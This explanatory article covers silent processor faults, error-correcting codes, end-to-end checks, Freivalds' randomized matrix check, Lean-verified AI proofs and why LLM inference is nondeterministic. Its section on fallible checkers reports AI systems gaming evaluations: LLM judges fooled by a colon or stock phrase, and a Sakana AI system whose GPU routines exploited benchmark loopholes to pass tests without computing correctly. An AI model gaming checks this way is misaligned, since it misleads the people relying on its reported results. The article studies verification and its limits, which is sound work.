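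Chipkill, a form of memory protection, uses such codes with each chip contributing one symbol. *SCREME* (2025), a paper on resilient memory, describes the common design, in which each symbol is eight bits and two additional chips hold check symbols. The controller can use the check symbols to recover the data if one chip fails completely. In DDR5 this requires two check chips for every eight data chips, or 25% more memory.

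Chipkill depends on spreading each block of data across several chips. In HBM and in the low-power memory used in phones, a single chip supplies the whole block, so a chip failure destroys both the data and the check bits. Symbol codes in these memories can repair only damage to a small part of the chip.

### Shannon's limit

In 1948 Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, proved that codes can make errors ever rarer without needing ever more check bits for each bit of data. Every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. At any rate below capacity, some code makes the chance of error as small as one likes, but no code can do so above capacity.

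For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity per transmitted bit is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If 1% of the bits flip, the channel capacity C is about 0.919, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry up to about 919 bits of information. The other 81 or so are the redundancy needed to locate the errors.

Shannon's proof uses codes chosen at random. If a channel flips 1% of the bits in a long block of n bits, there are about 2 to the power 0.081n likely patterns of flips, so the received word could plausibly have come from about that many sent words. A code that carries 0.85n bits of information uses only one in 2 to the power 0.15n of all possible words. The expected number of wrong codewords among the plausible ones is therefore about 2 to the power −0.069n, which shrinks towards zero as the block grows. Since random codes achieve this on average,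 at least one code must do at least as well.

The proof doesn't provide a practical code, and it ignores the time and work that decoding takes. The receiver must also wait for the end of a long block before decoding it. In *REACH*, a design for AI memory, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate the benefit of longer blocks when one bit in a thousand is wrong. Lengthening a Reed-Solomon block from 32 bytes to two kilobytes, with about the same proportion of check bits, reduces the chance of a decoding failure from 0.3% to about three in 100 trillion.

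The longer block also makes small writes inefficient. A program that changes 32 bytes in a random place must also update check bits that cover two kilobytes, and in the simplest design this moves 81 times as much data as the program changed. Xie and colleagues therefore give each 32-byte piece a short code that repairs common errors, and use the long code only when the short one fails. The failure also shows where the damage is, which helps because a Reed-Solomon code needs two check symbols to repair an error at an unknown position but only one if the position is known.

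Shannon assumed that noise follows fixed probabilities, but an attacker can choose which bits to change. Someone who knows a CRC's divisor can alter a message and compute a matching remainder, so the check will not detect the change.

### Wrong values with valid check bits

A code can detect only changes that occur between encoding and checking. Sheinwald and colleagues point out that some machines along a network route change a packet's header and then compute a new CRC. If the data are damaged after the machine checks the old CRC but before it computes the new one, the new CRC will match the damaged data. The machine can avoid this by adjusting the old CRC to reflect only the intended change, so the final receiver can still detect other damage.

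No such adjustment helps when the processor makes the mistake. Suppose it multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 11. The memory controller receives 11, computes the matching check bits and stores 01100110, a valid codeword. Every later read passes every check, and if a memory chip failed, chipkill would restore the incorrect 11.

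## Why do some processors compute wrong answers without any alarm?

Meta had a processor that made mistakes like multiplying 3 by 4 and getting 11. The company kept many files in compressed form. Before expanding a file, its software calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the size was zero. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) report in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that the calculation sometimes returned zero for a file that had contents. The software then wrote nothing and reported no error. Meta discovered the loss when applications requested the missing files.

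The engineers found the errors hard to trace because they happened only occasionally, on a job that ran across many machines. They logged every step until they had narrowed the search to one machine, whose own logs showed nothing wrong. Even there the errors came and went until the engineers ran the job as a single sequence of instructions. Then one of the processor's cores, the units that each run programs independently, failed every time on certain numbers.

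The size calculation raised 1.1 to a power and dropped the fraction. 1.1 to the power 53 is 156.24, so the result should have been 156, but core 59 always gave 0. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) lists other results from the same machine.

| Calculation | Faulty processor | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to the power −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 to the power 3 | 0 | 1 |
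| 1.1 to the power 52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1 to the power 53 | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1 to the power 107 | 32,809 | 26,854 |

The last result is more worrying than the zeros, because a file size of 32,809 looks plausible. To find the instruction responsible, the engineers extracted 430,000 lines of machine instructions and cut them down to 60 lines that still produced the mistake. When they ran this program on other servers, they found more faulty machines.

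### What is wrong with the silicon

A chip has billions of transistors, and a factory cannot make them all identical. Some switch more slowly than others or need a higher voltage. Each signal must reach the end of its circuit before the next tick of the processor's clock. If a weak transistor delays the signal, the circuit may record the wrong bit.

Whether a faulty processor computes a wrong answer depends partly on the numbers, because different numbers switch different transistors. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a processor that correctly computes 3 times 5 as 15 but gets 10 for 3 times 4. Voltage, clock speed and age also matter. In one of the paper's experiments, a device repeated the same calculation once a day for six months before it failed.

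Temperature strongly affects how often some faulty processors make errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, examined 27 faulty processors from Alibaba's data centres in detail. On six of them, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, a normal working temperature, and days of testing below that produced no errors. Another had a faulty core that made mistakes only when the other cores were busy. The other cores did not use the defective part, but they shared the same cooling, so their work heated the faulty core.

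The hardware raises no alarm because most of its arithmetic circuits have no check bits, and it has nothing to compare a newly calculated number with.

Manufacturers test every chip, but they make millions, so extra testing time is expensive. The tests also rely on simplified models of faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, which don't represent real defects accurately. Some weak chips pass and then fail within weeks or months. Others wear out, and heavily used circuits can wear out before the rest of the chip. Wear can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 14 defective Google servers that *ITHICA* studied ranged in age from six months to nearly seven years.

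### How many processors are faulty

Govindaraju calls the faulty cores in Google's fleet "mercurial" and extremely rare. Google gave only a rough frequency of a few cores per several thousand machines. Meta's engineers tested hundreds of thousands of machines, monitored the errors for more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors. A year later, they estimated that about one device in a thousand was faulty.

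Wang and colleagues give the most precise figures. Over 32 months from January 2021, they ran 633 test programs, supplied by the chip manufacturer, on more than a million processors in 28 data centres. About one processor in 2,800 (3.61 in every 10,000) was faulty, and the manufacturer confirmed that each of these was faulty.

Meta's rate is nearly three times as high, but the two results may not conflict. In the Alibaba data, the rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs and was not lower in newer chips. Two companies that buy different processors could therefore get very different averages. Wang and colleagues consider their result consistent with those of Google and Meta. The rates also depend on how good the tests are, and Alibaba later found faulty processors that its tests could not detect.

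The studies' findings differ more clearly on how many of a processor's cores a defect affects. Google reported that processors with several bad cores were unusual. But at Alibaba, every core was affected in about half of the faulty processors, although some of these cores failed thousands of times less often than others. Wang and colleagues suspect their tests were better at detecting faults in how cores share data.

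About 90% of Alibaba's faulty processors failed a test before they entered service. Most of these passed two rounds of testing, one after the chips arrived from the factory and one after delivery to the data centre, and failed only in the third, after engineers reinstalled the system software. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a processor is sound.

Many of the wrong answers were close to the correct value. Computers store numbers with decimal fractions in a form similar to scientific notation, and the flipped bits were usually in the less important digits. In the common 64-bit format, 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%. A program that looks for implausible values would miss nearly all of these. Errors in whole numbers were often larger, and about 40% of those in 32-bit integers changed the value by more than 100%.

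A faulty processor can also undermine the checks that protect data. In one case at Alibaba, a storage application kept reporting that customers' data did not match their checksums. After weeks of work, engineers found that the data were fine and a faulty processor was computing the checksums wrongly. The codes that rebuild lost blocks of data also rely on instructions that defects often affect, so a faulty processor can combine sound data into a corrupted block.

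### Testing servers that are already at work

Operators used to test a server when it arrived and assume that it would report any later fault. Because defective cores don't report their mistakes, Meta now tests servers throughout their lives with two tools. Fleetscanner tests machines that are idle for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair, and Ripple runs very short tests on machines that are serving users. Dixit and colleagues compared the two tools over about three years on one family of processor defects.

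| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | while the machine is idle | alongside production work |
| Tests run | 68 million in total | 2.5 billion a month |
| Average length of a test | about a minute | 0.04 seconds |
| Share of known defects found | 93% | 77% |
| Share found by this tool alone | 23% | 7% |

Both tools can find the same 70% of the defects, but Ripple takes about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months, because Fleetscanner must wait for each machine's next maintenance. Another 23% appear only in Fleetscanner's longer tests. Ripple finds the remaining 7%, which Fleetscanner can't find even with months of testing, because some defects appear only when a processor switches frequently between ordinary work and test instructions. Meta (2022) therefore recommends that operators of large fleets use both.

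These percentages exclude defects that both tools missed. Dixit and colleagues also note that the split differs for other kinds of defect.

Testing takes computing time away from work that earns money, so operators want to spend it on the tests that find faults. Alibaba tested its servers every three months and gave all 633 programs equal time. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues proposed giving more time to tests that had found faults before, especially on the same processor, and running them on hot chips. On six faulty processors, this cut a round of testing from 10.6 hours to about one hour and detected more of the known errors. Their system also slows down a program that makes the processor unusually hot, because some errors appear only at high temperatures.

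### Turning ordinary programs into tests

A test needs a way to detect wrong answers. Existing tests compare the result with a stored correct answer, repeat the work on another core, or reverse the calculation, for example by decrypting what they have just encrypted. Few ordinary programs allow such checks, and those that do usually reveal an error only at the end, if the error hasn't disappeared by then.

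*ITHICA* introduces a tool of the same name, from researchers at Stanford and Google, that can turn almost any program into a test of the processor. It works inside the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. After each arithmetic instruction, the tool inserts a copy with the same inputs and a comparison of the two results. If they differ, it reports which instruction failed. It also repeats memory reads and reads back what the program has written. The copied arithmetic makes a program about 2.2 times slower.

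Repeating a calculation on a defective core can expose an error even when the defect is permanent, because the second answer may differ from the first. The researchers showed this by simulating a simple processor with one signal stuck, so that it always indicated that a number had arrived from memory. The test program loaded two numbers and multiplied them twice. The first multiplication started before one of the numbers had arrived and used a zero instead. By the time the second one ran, the number had arrived, and the answer was correct. The defect was present both times, but its effect depended on what the processor had just been doing.

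The researchers then tried the tool on more than 3,000 Google servers suspected or known to be faulty. They started with Google's own test programs, whose built-in checks caught 64 defective servers. Duplicated instructions in the same programs caught 89, or 39% more. Duplicating instructions in programs that imitate Google's everyday workloads, which can't normally serve as tests, exposed 11 more.

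On the 14 servers studied most closely, the original instruction was wrong in 31% of the detections and the copy in 45%. In the remaining 24%, both were wrong but gave different answers. These cases can't be explained by one instruction using a faulty circuit and the other a sound one. On one server, the failing multiplication could run on only two circuits, and the original and the copy were often both wrong, so both had probably used the same faulty circuit.

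The method can't detect a core that makes exactly the same mistake both times. Core 59 at Meta, which gave 0 for 1.1 to the power 53 on every attempt, might have passed. The researchers argue that ordinary tests find such consistent defects more easily, and only six servers failed Google's built-in checks but passed the researchers' own. That is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than the totals suggest, because most servers were in the sample only after other tests or visible faults had drawn attention to them. Nobody knows what the results would be for a random sample of Google's fleet.

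The results also challenge Alibaba's account of what triggers an error. Wang and colleagues found that failing tests used the defective instruction far more often than passing tests. *ITHICA* examines 22 servers on which only one program had exposed a defect. On 13 of them, another program used the failing instruction more often without detecting anything. The sequence of instructions leading up to it mattered more. An instruction that failed in one place often worked in more than 99% of the other places in the program. This fits Govindaraju's observation that small changes to a program can greatly change how reliably it runs.

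A short program that repeats a suspect instruction may not expose a fault, even if heavy use of that instruction triggers errors. When the researchers isolated the failing instructions and ran each one by itself for 100 hours, only one of the 14 servers made a mistake. The 60-line program that reproduced Meta's fault may therefore have been a lucky exception. Wang and colleagues propose concentrating on tests that have worked before, which would save time but could miss defects that only an unfamiliar program would reveal.

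### Why the remedies for soft errors fall short

Correcting the value or repeating the calculation is enough after a particle strike, but not on a defective core, which keeps making mistakes. Repeating a calculation on that core may give the correct answer, the same wrong answer or a different wrong answer. Repeating it on a different processor is safer.

The lasting remedy is to take the defective part out of use. Companies usually retire the whole processor even if only one core is faulty. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the good cores when no more than two are defective, which wastes less hardware but relies on the tests to identify every bad core. Updating the processor's internal control code can work around some defects but not all, according to Govindaraju.

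A test for defective processors can also miss most errors and still succeed, because one detected error is enough reason to remove the machine. *ITHICA* uses this to reduce the slowdown its tool causes. When the tool compared the results of only every eighth instruction, the slowdown fell from 2.2 times to about 1.6 times, and it still found every server on which the full version had detected errors more than once. Protection against soft errors, however, has to catch every mistake that would change the program's output, because finding one doesn't help predict where the next will occur.

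A processor that becomes faulty the day after a regular test can corrupt data until the next one. This still happened at Alibaba, which tested its processors every three months. Running every program on two processors and comparing the results would catch most of these errors as they happen, but it would double the computing bill to guard against about one faulty chip in a few thousand. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile only for a small number of critical applications.

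## How can a result be checked without redoing all the work?

Running every program on two processors doubles the computing bill, and almost all of the extra money is spent repeating work that was right the first time. Many results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but checking them only requires multiplying them and comparing the product with the original number. The protection a checker gives depends on where it sits in the system and how often it accepts a wrong result.

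### Checking at the two ends

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) use the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B to ask where a check belongs. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and computer B reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. The disk may return wrong data. The software, a processor or a memory chip may make a mistake during the copy. The network may change, lose or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash halfway.

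A designer could protect every step of a file transfer separately, but that would require copying software without mistakes, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Saltzer and colleagues prefer to store a checksum with the file. After the transfer, computer B reads the file back from its disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to computer A, which compares it with the original. If the two differ, the program repeats the transfer. This comparison covers every step in between, including faults the designer never thought of. The program would need this check even with a perfect network, because the network is only one source of errors. Engineers call this reasoning the end-to-end argument.

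Without the final check, a network at MIT corrupted files unnoticed. It verified a checksum on each link between gateways, the computers that pass packets from one local network to the next, so programmers assumed it was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million it copied. The source files of an operating system passed through it many times, and their owners had to compare the damaged files with old listings by hand.

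Checks on the links are still useful because they save time. Suppose a network loses one message in 100 and a file needs 1,000 messages. If any loss means resending the whole file, the file arrives complete about once in 23,000 attempts. If the network resends only the lost messages, it sends about 1,010 messages in total. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat reliability in the lower layers as a performance question and see little reason to perfect it.

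"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" applies its argument to delivery receipts. The ARPANET notified the sender whenever it delivered a message, but the notice was of little use to programs because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Only a reply from the program at the far end could confirm that.

### What slips past the lower layers

Internet traffic usually carries two checks. A cyclic redundancy check protects a packet on each link, while TCP, the protocol that most internet programs use to exchange data, adds a weaker checksum that the sending computer calculates and the receiving computer verifies. In 2000 Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge reported that between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum, even though the link check should have missed only about one error in four billion. The link checks were working, but the packets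 had been corrupted in places those checks did not cover, such as the memory and software of the computers along the way.

Checksums can miss corrupted data. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a switch at Twitter that was corrupting packets. The receiving machines discarded most of them, but some corrupt data reached an in-memory cache, and the errors continued after engineers replaced the switch, until they emptied the cache. According to Jones, switches recalculate the Ethernet checksum, so it matched the damaged data, and a few packets also matched the TCP checksum by chance. He later added that an operating system bug had contributed, so the case is poor evidence of how often corrupted data passes both checks by chance alone.

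Disks have the same gap. A disk has its own error-correcting code and reports sectors it can't read, but its control software can write data to the wrong place or report a write that never happened. In *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues followed 1.53 million disks for 41 months in storage systems sold by Network Appliance. These systems stored their own checksum with every four-kilobyte block, along with a note of the file and position it belonged to.

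The checksums failed to match more than 400,000 times, on 3,855 disks, or about one disk in 400. Half of the affected disks had three mismatches or fewer, but one had 33,000. The mismatches often occurred in consecutive blocks, and a disk was more likely to have a mismatch if another disk in the same system had one.

A checksum cannot detect a write that never happened, because the old block is still there with its old, matching checksum. A note of which file the block belongs to can detect the missing write if the old data belonged to a different file. Such notes exposed errors of this kind on 365 disks. The disks could not have made this check themselves, because only the file system knows which file belongs where.

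Both checks work only when something reads the block. The systems therefore read through all their disks about every two weeks, which uncovered 49% of the mismatches on the cheaper class of disk and 73% on the more expensive one. Systems found about 8% while rebuilding a failed disk from the contents of the others, when the rebuild may depend on the damaged block.

### Checksums that go through the calculation

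An end-to-end checksum can't check a newly calculated number, because there is no original to compare it with. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) gives a way to check calculations on matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying matrices takes up much of the work in weather forecasting, engineering and AI. Each entry of the product is calculated by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results.

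*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives a small example. Matrix A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). The first entry of their product C is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, and the rows of C are (5, 6) and (7, 6).

Huang and Abraham add a row of column sums, (5, 7), to A and a column of row sums, −5 and 7, to B. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives C with an extra row of its column sums and an extra column of its row sums.

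| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Column sum | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The multiplication itself produces the numbers in the border, and each must equal the sum of the entries beside or above it. Suppose a processor calculates 9 instead of 6 in the first row. That row adds up to 14 instead of 11, and the second column to 15 instead of 12. The wrong entry is where the row and column cross, and both sums are 3 too high, so the computer can correct it by subtracting 3. A memory code would not detect this error, because the 9 was already wrong when it was stored.

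Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method, and the added row and column of checksums increase that by about 0.2%. The check assumes that a single fault damages few entries, so Huang and Abraham spread the work across many processors and allow for one faulty processor at a time.

Some mistakes leave all the sums unchanged. If a fault swaps the two columns of C, the rows become (6, 5) and (6, 7). The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and both columns still add up to 12. Ji and colleagues point out that faults in memory addressing swap rows and columns in practice.

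### Checking with a random vector

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check for matrix multiplication that no fixed pattern of errors can always escape. The University of Washington lecture notes *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. The check uses a vector v, a single column of numbers. If C is the product of matrices A and B, then C times v must equal A times (B times v), because grouping the multiplications differently doesn't change the result.

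The check picks each number in v at random from 0 and 1, so with two columns there are four possible vectors. Here is what each one does to the version of C with swapped columns.

| v | B times v | A times (B times v) | Swapped C times v | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (0, 1) | (−6, 6) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | yes |
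| (1, 1) | (−5, 7) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | no |

The vector (1, 1) simply adds up each row, which is why Huang and Abraham's row sums missed the swap.

Comparing A(Bv) with Cv, where v is a random vector of 0s and 1s, misses a wrong matrix product C at most half the time, whatever the error and however large the matrices. If C is wrong, at least one entry is off. Suppose every number in v is fixed except the one that multiplies this entry. Changing that number from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two results in that entry's row by the amount of the error, so they can agree for 0 or for 1 but not for both.

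Each new random vector halves the chance of missing an error, so after 20 vectors a wrong product passes less than once in a million times. A correct product always passes. Each vector requires multiplying a matrix by a vector three times. For matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, that takes three million multiplications of single numbers, so 20 vectors need 60 million, or 6% of the billion needed to multiply the matrices again.

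*Maverick* (2026), a proposal for running language models on rented computers whose owner need not be trusted, uses a stronger version of this check. It works with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, and picks the entries of v from the whole range. The chance of missing an error with one vector is then at most one divided by the number of possible values. *Maverick* also shows that checking a matrix multiplied by a single vector this way takes about as much work as doing the multiplication again.

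Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the two sides rarely match exactly and the check needs a tolerance. Errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected. A tolerance that is too tight raises false alarms, though Huang and Abraham thought these were often better than an inaccurate result. Ji and colleagues draw the numbers in v from a bell curve instead of using 0 and 1. This makes missing an error practically impossible in exact arithmetic, but with rounding the chance of a miss depends on how large the error is compared with the rounding.

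The vector must remain unknown until the answer is fixed, because somebody who knew that the checker would use (1, 1) could submit the swapped matrix and pass every time. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes removing even some of the randomness, while staying faster than matrix multiplication, as a longstanding challenge. The paper makes progress for products with few wrong entries.

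Random checks also let people verify computations that are too large for them to repeat. The mathematics paper *Explicit $H_3$ relation in the diagrammatic Hecke category* (2026) depends on a large computation, and its program includes a quick version of Freivalds' check so that readers can test the result on any computer.

### Proofs written by AI

Freivalds' check works equally well whether a careful program, a defective processor or a language model produced the matrix. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies it to a matrix product that a language model proposes. This suggests that an unreliable generator can be used safely if a small, trustworthy checker examines every answer, because wrong answers are then rejected and waste only time.

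Mathematics provides the best examples. People and AI systems can use the language Lean to write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. This program, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, regardless of how plausible the argument looks.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

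The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), their checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the Lean version of the hypothesis means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether its final theorem is that hypothesis, and whether the proof passes only because of a bug in the kernel. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written in ordinary prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

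Liu (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, describes the checks on Alpöge's proof. Experts in Lean and number theory reviewed the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was identical to the version in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different teams in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Its main theorems rely on only three standard axioms. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which makes it very unlikely that a defective processor caused a false step to be accepted.

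People had to review the statement because a kernel can guarantee only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, not that it expresses what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but carelessly defines a prime as any positive number that divides itself. Every positive number fits this definition, so the statement becomes trivial (100 is 1 + 99, for example), and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

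A proof also covers only its statement. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. One counterexample is enough, and the Lean proof supplies one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's six accompanying papers make further claims, such as that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the Lean theorem leaves out. The lead paper also reaches a counterexample by a different route, through a theory that Kim Morrison helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted but pointed out that this route had no Lean proof yet and so might be wrong.

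### Checkers that make mistakes

Most work has no checker as strict as Lean's kernel. Programmers rely on test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests miss any mistake that affects only other inputs. Developers often have one language model judge another's essays, summaries and advice.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are right and the checker accepts 594 of them. It also accepts 20 of the 400 wrong ones. So 594 of the 614 accepted answers are right, or about 97%.

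When the generator is weaker, the answers that the same checker accepts are much less likely to be right, because more of the answers it receives are wrong. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right, for checkers that all accept 99% of right answers.

| Generator is right | Checker accepts 20% of wrong answers | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 55% | 83% | 96% |
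| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

A checker that developers have tried only on easy questions may disappoint on hard ones even if its error rates stay the same, and in practice those rates may well rise.

Retrying until a checker accepts an answer makes it more likely that a wrong answer gets through. If a generator can't solve a question and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts one within 20 independent attempts is 64%. Repeating Freivalds' check on the same matrix product makes accepting a wrong product less likely, because each repetition uses a new random vector and a single mismatch is enough to reject the product. Repeating a fallible check in this way helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake each time.

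Requiring more checks can also cause correct work to be rejected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an example in which a reviewer must divide a fixed amount of effort among several checks of a matrix product. With four checks, the risk of accepting a wrong product is too high, and with six or more, a correct product is too likely to fail. Only five checks keep both risks within the required limits.

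Measurements suggest that 5% is a realistic or even optimistic figure for tests. In 2025 You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu examined software repairs by three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems that scores each repair by running tests. The benchmark scored 7.8% of the repairs as correct although they failed the developers' full set of tests. Of the repairs that passed the benchmark, 29.6% behaved differently from the human programmer's repair on some input. A difference is not always a mistake, but when the researchers inspected these repairs by hand, more than a quarter were certainly wrong.

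*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models grading answers against a reference solution often accepted a reply that was only a colon or a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." A judge may do well on ordinary answers and still have gaps like these, and a generator trained to satisfy the judge can learn to exploit them.

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) discusses an AI system from Sakana AI that wrote fast routines for graphics processors. Some of the routines exploited loopholes in the benchmark, so they passed the visible tests without doing the calculation correctly.

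Veit attributes part of the trouble to missing specifications, the same problem that arises with formal statements. He cites a comparison of 87,840 AI models run on five makes of chip. The outputs differed from those of an Nvidia chip for 0.2% of the models on AMD's chip and 14.1% on Apple's, and no chip reported an error. A disagreement does not show which chip is wrong, and the comparison found a faulty operation on the Nvidia chip too. Veit proposes that developers specify, for each routine, which inputs it must handle, which calculation counts as correct and how much deviation they allow.

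He also asks test developers to try every test on three versions of a routine: a correct one, an obviously broken one, and one that is wrong but passes basic tests. An example of the third is a routine that does one step at lower precision, so its results are good for most inputs but drift too far from the correct ones when certain intermediate values are large. If a test accepts this version, its developers can learn that it is too weak before they use it to judge work of unknown quality.

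## Why does the same AI model give different answers to the same question?

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even on the same chip. This can happen because the software picks words at random, because working hardware rounds its sums differently from one chip or run to another, or because something has gone wrong. Only a fault needs a repair, but all three causes can look alike to the user.

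### Randomness by choice

A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token, a process called sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The software divides each score s by the temperature T, and a token's probability is then proportional to e^(s/T). Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

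| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

Dividing by 0 is impossible, so temperature 0 is a convention for always taking the token with the highest score.

Developers can repeat this kind of randomness exactly. A computer usually generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide explains how to set a seed, but describes the results only as "(mostly) deterministic outputs". In 2025 Anthropic warned in its documentation that even temperature 0 would not make results fully deterministic. Two of its later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, reject any temperature other than the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting one can also return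 an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October.

### Why the order of addition matters

At temperature 0 the model makes no random choices, so the remaining differences must come from the scores. Computer arithmetic rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a machine that keeps only three digits stores 1,250.

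Because the machine rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0. The sum in the brackets needs 22 digits, but the format holds only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. The hardware works correctly in both cases. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, four of them the negatives of the other four, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

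Calculating a language model's scores involves repeatedly adding long rows of numbers. A graphics processor splits this work among many cores in a way that depends on how much work there is.

### How other people's requests change an answer

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch to keep all its cores busy. The batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the batch size changes the way a two-core processor adds a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, each core adds two of the numbers, and the processor then combines the two partial sums. If the batch has four rows, each core has enough work to take whole rows, so one core adds all four numbers in sequence.

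Suppose processors kept only three significant digits and had to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If one core adds 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Another core adds 4 + 4 and gets 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A single core that adds the numbers in order rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 three times and ends with 1,000. The exact answer is 1,012. Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller, but they arise in the same way.

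The same model can give different answers to the same question because servers process requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on what other users send. No content leaks from one user to another. A server that received exactly the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, would return exactly the same answers. Running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which processor core finishes first, although a popular explanation blames the unpredictable order. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got the same bits every time.

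Most of these differences are too small to change a word. They matter when two tokens have almost the same score, because a change in the last digit can then decide which one scores higher. The model reads its own text before writing each new token, so after one changed word it continues from a different text.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

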